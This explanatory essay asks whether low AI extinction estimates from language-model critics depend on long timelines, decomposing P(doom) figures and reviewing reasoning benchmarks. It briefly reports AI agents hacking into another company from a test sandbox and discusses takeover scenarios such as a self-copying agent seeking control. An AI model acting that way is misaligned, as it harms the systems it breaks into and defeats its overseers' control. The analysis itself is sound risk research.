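# Do low AI risk estimates from language model critics depend on long timelines?

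## What the critics doubt and what their estimates say

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely the technology is to wipe out humanity. Some put the chance above one in ten within a decade, and others put it near zero. The second group includes several well-known critics of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These critics doubt that LLMs can reason reliably or understand the text they produce. This doubt could explain their low estimates, since a machine that cannot reason is unlikely to overpower humanity. But a critic could also give a low estimate because they expect capable machines to come much later, or for reasons that have little to do with LLMs.

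The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, after three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI. In posts that TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe everyone out before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by September 10 and that a top Pentagon official dismissed the warning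 as a "doom loop."

Critics of LLMs dismissed it too. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, said readers did not need to worry about that particular scenario. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes a gentler post, in which Marcus disagreed with Coxon about timing but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in an interview for Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that extinction did not worry him "at all."

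Part of the dispute was over an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon called such events warning shots, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that the agents acted "entirely of their own accord." LeCun told Forlini that the agents had followed their instructions, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test software. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who likewise blamed the people who had failed to make the test safe. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A system can follow its instructions and still do something that nobody wanted, and an insecure sandbox would presumably be a bigger problem with a more capable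 system inside it.

The alarmed researchers and the critics have similar views of the risk from current models. Hubinger wrote that this risk is low. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. So a critic who shows that a current LLM fails at some task has not yet contradicted Hubinger, whose estimate concerns systems that do not exist. The failure is evidence against his estimate only if it helps predict when those systems will arrive or what they will be like.

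### The terms of the dispute

To make an LLM, developers first train a neural network on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This stage is called pretraining, and it was Coxon's job. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason in steps before answering, and use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. An agent is a model that uses such tools to work through a long task with little supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes agents that compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts with suppliers, and adds that they remain prone to errors.

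The warnings are about *advanced AI*, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. People in the industry more often speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about what it is. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* defines it as AI that can match or exceed humans in most tasks. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* gives the usual definition as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the average human. "Most" and "any" differ enough that two people could disagree about whether the same machine is AGI. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia were heralding an "AGI era" the week Coxon resigned.

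Superintelligence is a higher bar. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* uses the definition from a petition to halt its development, which describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hubinger expects it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research that produces a better one, which then does the next round of research. If each round goes faster than the last, the step from advanced AI to superintelligence could be short. People who expect such a loop therefore give near dates, and their estimates depend heavily on whether AI can do research.

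In a *takeover*, the outcome most of the alarmed researchers have in mind, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Existential catastrophe* is broader and also covers a permanent collapse of civilization or, in some definitions, a permanent loss of human control. People might survive a takeover but have no say in their future, and an engineered virus could in principle kill everyone without AI seizing power. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist, insists that he is talking about extinction. He told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means literally everyone on the planet dying, and that he thinks this is the most likely outcome. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's at Anthropic, wrote more loosely of extinction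 "or similarly bad outcomes."

### What a P(doom) leaves out

Researchers call their estimates *P(doom)*, which Axios defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. People usually quote only the percentage. The table lists some of these figures with the outcome and deadline for each. Several come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

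| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom," unspecified | none given | Axios |
| Max Tegmark, MIT professor | "way above 50%" | loss of control, if the race to build superintelligent robots goes unchecked | next few decades | CBS News |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
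| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | none given | Ghaffary |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | extinction | none given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | death of all humans | ten years | TheWrap |
| Yann LeCun | no number; "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust | "doom," unspecified | none given | Axios |

These people can't be ranked by the size of their numbers, because the numbers cover different outcomes and conditions. Amodei's 25% is larger than Hubinger's 10%, but it covers things going really, really badly, which could happen without human extinction, so Amodei could be the less worried of the two about extinction. Tegmark's figure is higher still, but it covers only loss of control, over a longer period, and assumes that nobody restrains the race. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, also gave a conditional warning.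 He expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better alignment, and says that "most people could die" if that happens. That would fall short of extinction, and his warning doesn't include how likely he thinks it is that anyone will build superintelligence under those conditions.

Differences in dates cause as much trouble. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, roughly four years off, and Hubinger of the next ten years. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times explainer conflates the two periods, attributing to researchers an estimate of more than 10% "this decade." Marcus's headline denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030. This responds directly to Coxon but doesn't rule out Hubinger's number, because someone could accept the headline and still put most of the danger between 2031 and 2036. Hinton's 10–20% estimate has no deadline, but he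 also told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Together, his two figures would put at least half of the total risk in the next ten years, though he probably didn't mean anything so exact.

A P(doom) estimate may also not specify what would cause the catastrophe. Axios describes two broad paths, in which people either use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Someone who gives 5% because a terrorist group might design a pathogen with an LLM's help could, without contradiction, think an AI takeover is impossible.

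Even a figure with a date, an outcome and a cause can hide what its author believes, because it combines two judgments. Leaving aside catastrophes that weaker systems might bring about, the arithmetic is

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(advanced AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given advanced AI by then).

The last term is a *conditional estimate*, which here means the chance that advanced AI kills everyone if it arrives. Two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give a 2% chance of extinction within ten years. Anna thinks advanced AI has only a 4% chance of arriving in that time, but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does (0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02). Ben thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving and a 2.5% chance of killing everyone if it does (0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02). If both learned that advanced AI was certain to arrive well within the ten years, and changed none of their other views,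 Anna's estimate would rise to 50% because it depended on a long timeline, while Ben's would rise only to 2.5%.

A more basic complaint is that none of these numbers measures anything. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND calls the forecasts "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. The complaint is fair, though it does not favor the skeptics. An estimate near zero also rests on untestable assumptions, and LeCun too says that any guess is a wild one. One can still examine whether the reasons a person gives for a number would support it.

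### Four critics and their doubts

The critics who appear most often in this dispute have different doubts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that LLMs are reliable, and in an interview with GZERO Media some years ago he called them the least reliable AI technique ever to go mainstream. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now the founder of AMI Labs, doubts that enlarging LLMs will ever produce human-level intelligence. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) reproduces a clip that circulated in September in which he says so bluntly. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for chatbots, doubts that there is any understanding behind their output. She says in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that readers imagine a mind behind the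 text where none exists. Mitchell, whose website describes research on abstraction and analogy in humans and machines, doubts that words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" fit what these systems do.

Only some of these doubts are about timing. Marcus writes that superintelligent machines do not exist yet but presumably will eventually, so for him the present weakness of LLMs is at least partly a matter of time. LeCun doubts the method, and his doubt would hold however long engineers kept enlarging LLMs. It would no longer apply once somebody found a better design, which could happen soon or take decades.

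Bender's position is harder to translate into a timeline. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If so, it is unclear what would count as the arrival of advanced AI. She told El Español that people who predict doom and people who promise utopia tell the same fictional story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent. Giving her risk estimate as 0% would answer for her a question she thinks is badly posed. Mitchell's point about vocabulary doesn't yield an estimate either, because a machine might do dangerous things whether or not "reasoning" is the right word for how it does them. She would need a further argument to draw a conclusion about risk from that point.

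Critics of LLMs who give extinction a very low probability, or dismiss the question, may mean that it won't happen for a long time or that machines like these won't cause it. They may also have another reason, such as believing that machines will never want control or that the damage they do will stop well short of killing everyone.

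## Four premises that can turn a doubt about capability into a low estimate

An argument from an LLM's failures to a low estimate of extinction risk needs at least one more premise, and four are common. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes a version of each: AGI is too far off, AI can't generate novel plans, AI can be just a tool, and superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic. People often fail to distinguish these premises, which makes it hard to tell what would change their minds.

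### The four premises

The *distant-arrival premise* is that advanced AI is unlikely to exist by the date the estimate covers. Someone who expects human-level machines in the 2300s can put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2100 near zero and still believe that those machines will probably kill everyone once they exist. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written against the skeptics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report a common argument that superintelligence is hundreds or even thousands of years away, so safety research now would waste effort. They reply that making AI safe might take even longer. That is a decent reason to start safety research early, but not a reason to raise an estimate for 2100.

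The *incapacity premise* is that the systems that exist by that date are too unreliable to carry out a takeover. For example, an AI agent with a motive to take over might start copying itself onto thousands of servers, but misread a network address on the second day and trip an alarm. Critics often defend this premise by pointing out that small errors add up over a long plan. The premise could hold even after advanced AI arrives, since a machine that matches people at cognitive work may still be unable to conquer them, just as no group of people has conquered all the others. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that AI might not need to be cleverer than people if there is enough of it. They imagine millions of human-level systems that control much of the economy and many weapons.

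The *no-motive premise* is that AI systems will have no goals of their own that would lead them to seek control. A system might be able to design a virus or empty a bank account but do neither until somebody asks. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025), then a mathematics student at George Washington University, described three ways this could come true: AI might have no goals of its own, it might have goals that already match people's, or it might want so little that it leaves the rest of the world alone, like a monk in a cave. He gave the third possibility only an 8% chance, because even an AI that wanted very little would have a reason to get rid of people who might threaten what it had.

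Even if the no-motive premise is true, AI could be involved in killing everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the possible cases by who meant to kill: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. The premise rules out deliberate killing by the AI and some of the cases in which nobody meant to kill, such as an AI that seizes power for another purpose and starves people as a side effect. It doesn't rule out a government or a cult using an obedient AI to kill everyone.

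The *limited-harm premise* is that AI may do great damage, but the damage will stop well short of extinction. Terrorists might use a chatbot's help to make a pathogen that kills fifty million people. That would be one of the worst events in history, but more than 99% of humanity would survive. The premise can also apply to AI takeovers. In a comment on Robins's post, Peter Wildeford put his P(doom) at 20–30% but literal extinction below 5%, because people might lose control of their future but survive.

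The failures of LLMs directly support the incapacity premise, and they also support the distant-arrival premise if they look hard to fix. They give little support to the no-motive premise, because a clumsy system can still pursue a goal, and even less to the limited-harm premise, because the number of people a pathogen kills depends mostly on biology, medicine and how far apart people live. A critic who relies on the limited-harm premise could change their mind about LLMs entirely and keep roughly the same risk estimate.

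There are other reasons for a low estimate. Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which humanity bans research into more powerful AI, and one in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone who counts on detection could give a low estimate while accepting that capable machines are coming soon, that some will seek control, and that a successful takeover would kill everyone.

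### Three routes to one percent

The arithmetic for Anna and Ben, the invented forecasters who both gave 2%, left out catastrophes that weaker systems might bring about. With those included, it becomes

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A).

Here A is the arrival of advanced AI by some date, and C is catastrophe by the same date. P(C|A) is the conditional estimate, and P(C|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI doesn't arrive by then.

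Some models drop the last term. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set the risk from AI at zero unless "transformative AI" arrives, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They acknowledge that this ignores accidents and deliberate misuse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how AI could also cause catastrophe without superintelligence, by gradually weakening economies and political systems until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, bases his estimate on a chain of premises about power-seeking AI before 2070. He calls the result a lower bound because such a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false.

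Three more invented forecasters, Clara, Daniel and Elif, all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1%.

| Forecaster | P(A) by 2100 | P(C given A) | P(C given not A) | P(C) by 2100 | P(C) if A is certain by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara: distant arrival | 2% | 50% | 0% | 1% | 50% |
| Daniel: arrival without takeover | 90% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.99% | 1.1% |
| Elif: misuse with limited harm | any value | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

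Clara's estimate, like Anna's, depends on a long timeline. Daniel, like Ben, expects advanced AI to arrive, but he thinks it almost certainly won't take over, perhaps because he accepts the no-motive premise. Elif worries about people misusing AI. She puts the chance of grave misuse at 50%, and the chance that such misuse causes extinction at 2% (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). She gives the same figures whether or not advanced AI arrives, so P(A) doesn't affect her total.

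If all three learned that advanced AI was certain to exist by 2035, Clara's estimate would rise to 50% and the other two would barely change. This assumes, for simplicity, that their conditional estimates stay fixed. But arrival in 2035 would leave less time for safety research beforehand and 65 years for something to go wrong before 2100, so Daniel might reasonably raise his estimate to 2% or 3%, which is still far below Clara's.

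Growiec and Prettner do a similar exercise with real people's names attached. They split P(doom) into the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals then conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't be corrected if they go wrong later (p₄):

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% probability gets a risk estimate of about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, and gives 30% to takeover, 30% to misaligned goals and 50% to a failure of correction, gets about 20%. If the first person also became certain that it would arrive, their estimate would double to 37.5%. The second person's estimate wouldn't change, because they are already certain.

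Growiec and Prettner represent LeCun's view with a 50% chance of arrival and a 1% chance for each later step, which comes to about 0.01%. Making arrival certain would only raise that to 0.02%. If these were LeCun's own figures, his low estimate would barely depend on timelines. But Growiec and Prettner chose the figures to fit a P(doom) attributed to him, and they warn readers not to treat them as his. They know of nobody who has asked experts for the separate probabilities.

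### From present weakness to lasting weakness

Critics often argue from what LLMs can't do now. Written out in full, an argument of this kind for a low estimate by 2100 looks something like this:

1. Today's LLMs can't do X reliably.
2. An AI takeover would require doing X reliably.
3. So today's LLMs can't take over.
4. No AI system will do X reliably before 2100.
5. So an AI takeover before 2100 is very unlikely.

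The third step follows from the first two, and Hubinger and Coxon would agree with it, since both think the risk from current models is low. The fourth step claims that the weakness will last, which no number of examples of the first step can establish. It is easy to leave out because a vivid demonstration of failure makes it feel unnecessary. An estimate for today can be low without it, but an estimate for 2100 can't rest on the incapacity premise unless the weakness lasts. A critic who uses the premise over that period is therefore making a long-range forecast about technology, much as Clara is.

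A toy calculation illustrates how strong that forecast has to be. Suppose researchers have a 2% chance each year of removing the weakness. They would then have about an 18% chance of removing it within ten years and about a 78% chance by 2100. If this weakness were the only obstacle to advanced AI, Clara would have to put the yearly chance at about one in 3,700 to keep P(A) down to 2% for the rest of the century. Real research doesn't advance at a constant rate, but a doubt strong enough to support a low estimate for 2036 can be much too weak to support one for 2100.

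Cappelen and colleagues cite Marcus as a prominent defender of the view that enlarging LLMs won't produce AGI, because the ability to plan doesn't come from scale. They reply that this may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia, and since they are asking whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, a delay of several decades hardly affects their answer. Such a delay could matter a great deal to someone estimating the risk by 2100, and Marcus's objection deserves more weight in that estimate than they give it.

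LeCun objects only to LLMs, so his objection would support just part of the fourth step. The argument also depends on nobody finding a better design before 2100, which is a separate forecast.

Some critics would say that nobody can see a path from present systems to AGI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy allow that this may be true, but they discuss it under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry." The criticism implied by that heading is partly fair, because if nobody knows the path, nobody knows that it is long. But the same ignorance is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure the path is short.

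Forecasts that a weakness will last can also fail quickly. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually strong forecasting records, had given this a 2.3% chance, according to Robins (2026) in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. This miss suggests caution about giving any AI development a 2% chance over 75 years. It doesn't mean that every weakness is about to disappear, and competition problems have the advantage that their solutions are fairly easy to check.

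### Three tests of what an estimate rests on

Critics rarely publish the separate parts of their estimates, so other people have to ask. The most direct test is to ask for the conditional estimate, which is how likely advanced AI would be to kill everyone by 2100 if it existed by 2035. Clara would answer 50%, and Daniel and Elif about 1%.

A low estimate can require high confidence that humanity would survive powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who gives at most an 80% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, that person must give at least a 75% chance that something else saves humanity if such AI emerges (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). Keeping the risk at or below 1% takes at least a 95% chance. They count some outcomes short of extinction as destruction, so a person who thinks those outcomes are likelier than extinction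 could reach a low extinction estimate more easily.

People may picture different machines when they answer the question. A critic who thinks of AI as a tool will probably imagine a very good tool. If the questioner specifies that the machine has goals of its own, the critic has to give up the no-motive premise before answering. It is better to ask twice, once with the goals specified and once without, and compare the answers.

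Another test is to lengthen the horizon and see how much the estimate rises. Suppose Clara thinks advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2200. If her conditional estimate stays at 50%, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 raises her overall estimate from 1% to 30%. Elif's estimate would rise too, because another century gives people more opportunities to misuse AI, but only to about 2.3% if the yearly risk stayed constant.

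Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million, according to *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. For a hundred years, he said only that it was "much less than 100%," which could mean 1% or 40%, so his confidence about the decade plainly doesn't extend to the century. This fits a belief that advanced AI is far off, and he did call other people's timelines out of touch with reality. But he also thought a very sudden leap in AI capability extremely unlikely, and he doubted that AI would need to fight people for resources they were eager to hand over. We can't tell from the two estimates alone which of these beliefs led to them.

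The remaining test is to ask what evidence would raise the estimate. Clara should raise hers if AI starts to do the research that leads to advanced AI. Someone who relies on the incapacity premise should raise theirs if agents finish long, difficult projects without help, and someone who relies on the no-motive premise should if a model tries to gain control without being told to. Elif might raise hers if a study suggested that one pathogen could reach even the most isolated populations.

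Robins made this kind of change in June 2025. He told Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, that an Anthropic paper on misaligned AI agents had led him to cut his probability that AI will be aligned with human interests by default from 40% to 15%. His view of when AGI would arrive didn't change. People can be wrong about what would persuade them, so a change that has already happened is better evidence than a promise to change. A critic who can't name any evidence may be rejecting the question, as Bender seems to, or may hold the low estimate for reasons that have little to do with AI research.

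### A low estimate that did not depend on long timelines

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom). Robins, unusually, published the parts of his estimate, in 2025 and again in 2026. He isn't a critic of LLMs and says he lacks technical expertise, but his figures are useful because they show where a low number came from and what happened when he changed his mind.

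Robins borrowed his framework from Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. Shapira lists eleven claims that would let a person reject the argument for doom, which he calls the Doom Train. The first is "AGI isn't coming soon." Robins assigned probabilities to most of the claims, including a 15% chance of no AGI by 2040, and combined them in a flowchart to get what he called his inside view.

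Carlsmith warns that adding premises to a long chain like this tends to lower the final estimate because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, although using very few can hide how many things have to go wrong. Shapira told Robins that the stops on the train aren't independent and that multiplying their probabilities gives only a rough approximation.

In 2025 Robins then multiplied his inside-view estimate by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought humanity would probably be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem alarmed.

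| Date | Inside view | Adjustment | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | 30.63% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 2.76% |
| June 23, 2025 | about 37.5% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 3.38% |
| August 6, 2026 | 42.22% | 40% weight on the inside view, 60% on the superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

The original 2025 post gave 2.76%, and Robins revised it to 3.38% that same year after he lost confidence in alignment by default. During the debate with Shapira, he changed some of his factors and raised the estimate to 8%, but his 2026 article uses 3.38% as the starting point.

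So his published estimate rose about fivefold in a little over a year, mostly because he changed his method. The three factors from 2025 multiply to 0.09, so the published number could never exceed 9%, even if the inside view were 100%, as a reader pointed out under the original post. Robins also called them Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds, but he multiplied the probability. Applied to the odds, they would have turned 37.5% into about 5%.

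In 2026 he dropped two of the factors. He no longer thought humanity's survival so far was good evidence, since nobody would be around to record an extinction, and he noted that AI companies now warn about the danger themselves. He kept the superforecasters but averaged his own number with theirs, a median of 0.88% for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. If he had kept the 2025 factors, his new inside view would have given 3.8%, less than half a percentage point above the old estimate.

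He did shorten his timelines, cutting the chance of no AGI by 2040 from 15% to 5% and citing better agents and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. If doom requires AGI, as it does on the Doom Train, dividing his inside view by the chance that AGI arrives by 2040 gives his estimate of doom given AGI. That estimate was about 44% in both June 2025 (37.5 ÷ 0.85) and August 2026 (42.22 ÷ 0.95). He had become less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness but more hopeful that people could stop a misaligned AGI, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Almost all of the net rise in his inside view therefore came from expecting AGI sooner. The rise was small because he had already expected AGI fairly soon.

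The conditional test shows that Robins's 2025 estimate depended little on his own timeline. If he had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2040, his estimate would have risen only from 3.38% to about 4%. His published number was low mainly because he deferred to other people, especially the superforecasters, and deference isn't one of the four premises. His estimate may still have depended indirectly on timelines, if the superforecasters gave low numbers because they expected advanced AI to come late.

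## The claim that language models cannot reason reliably

Critics who say LLMs can't reason may mean that LLMs don't reason at all and only reproduce patterns from their training text. They may mean that LLMs reason but fail unpredictably, so a right answer to one question is weak evidence that they will get the next one right. Or they may mean that LLMs fail on problems unlike those in their training data, even if they do well on familiar ones.

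These claims lead to different forecasts. If LLMs don't reason at all, advanced AI probably can't exist until something else replaces them. If they reason but fail now and then, checking their work may be enough. If they fail only on unfamiliar problems, they could be very useful but still unable to do original research, the ability that matters most to people who expect recursive self-improvement.

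### School arithmetic with the numbers changed

Two tests by researchers at Apple did much to spread doubt that LLMs can reason reliably. The earlier one, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), started with GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. LLMs did well on GSM8K, but the problems had been online for years, so the models might have memorized them. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 ways, and tested 25 models on the new problems. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses that changed the calculation, and trick versions with a clause that did not affect the answer.

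In one trick question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
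| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the steps in their training data. The scores they reported support this much better for the small models than for the large ones. Changing the names and numbers lowered GPT-4o's score by a tenth of a percentage point. Adding two clauses more than halved Phi-3-mini's score but didn't lower that of o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason in steps before answering. The irrelevant clause lowered all four models' scores, though o1-preview's fell least. LLMs seem to have this weakness to different degrees rather than lack the ability to reason altogether.

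Some of the smaller drops may also be noise. Other researchers objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong statistical test to compare the original problems with the renumbered ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their test but acknowledged that the difference would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The drops on the trick questions, which range from 19 to 67 points in the table, are much harder to attribute to chance. But some of those questions are unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader might reasonably think the donation should affect the answer.

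### The Tower of Hanoi and the replies

The following year, four of the same researchers and two others published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. They took 25 samples at each level of difficulty and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

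Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. At about eight disks, which take 255, its accuracy collapsed. Other models collapsed at their own thresholds, and they wrote less reasoning as they approached them, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Claude could make about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower, but in River Crossing it went wrong after about four, even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the result mainly supports the claim that LLMs fail on unfamiliar problems.

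The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At least one of its objections was correct, although Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismissed the reply as an error-ridden joke. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved.

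Lawsen also objected that long answers exceed the models' limit on tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 leaves room for solutions with at most 12 or 13 disks. He instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, but he ran too few trials for good statistics.

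Shojaee and colleagues then removed the towers of more than 12 disks and the impossible crossings. The collapse remained, because it came well before either cutoff. Lawsen had also noticed the early collapse and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short to save space. That explanation doesn't fit the errors very well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and a model that was only saving space should have left its list of moves unfinished.

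A better defense of the models is that even rare errors add up over a long answer. Lawsen calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy on each token would produce a perfect 10,000-token answer, about the length a ten-disk tower needs, less than 37% of the time. But a constant error rate can't explain the whole collapse either. A model that solved five disks 98% of the time, and was equally likely to make an error on every move, would solve eight disks about 85% of the time. Each move must have been harder in the larger puzzles. So the reasoning models of early 2025 really were weak at carrying out long procedures step by step, though they could write a program to do the same job.

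### The record in late 2026

AI systems now do well on both tests. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, specialized systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and general models scored 35 in 2025 and a perfect 42 in 2026. Scores rose faster on FrontierMath, a much harder test from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and its successor Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%.

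AI has also solved problems that no human had. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. On September 8 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that the solution came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. In October OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted limit on how fast algorithms could solve certain problems.

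The claim that LLMs can't reason at all doesn't fit this record. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves defined logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a novel goal, and no one had written a solution to Navier–Stokes for a model to copy. LeCun's version has also become harder to defend. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes him from a 2025 podcast describing an LLM as a system with gigantic memory and retrieval that doesn't invent new solutions.

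In May, Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* included comments by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who attributed the Erdős result to a patient, systematic search and denied that the result made the model smarter than mathematicians. That may describe the method well, but mathematicians also search, and such a search is still reasoning when it is guided by a wide knowledge of techniques.

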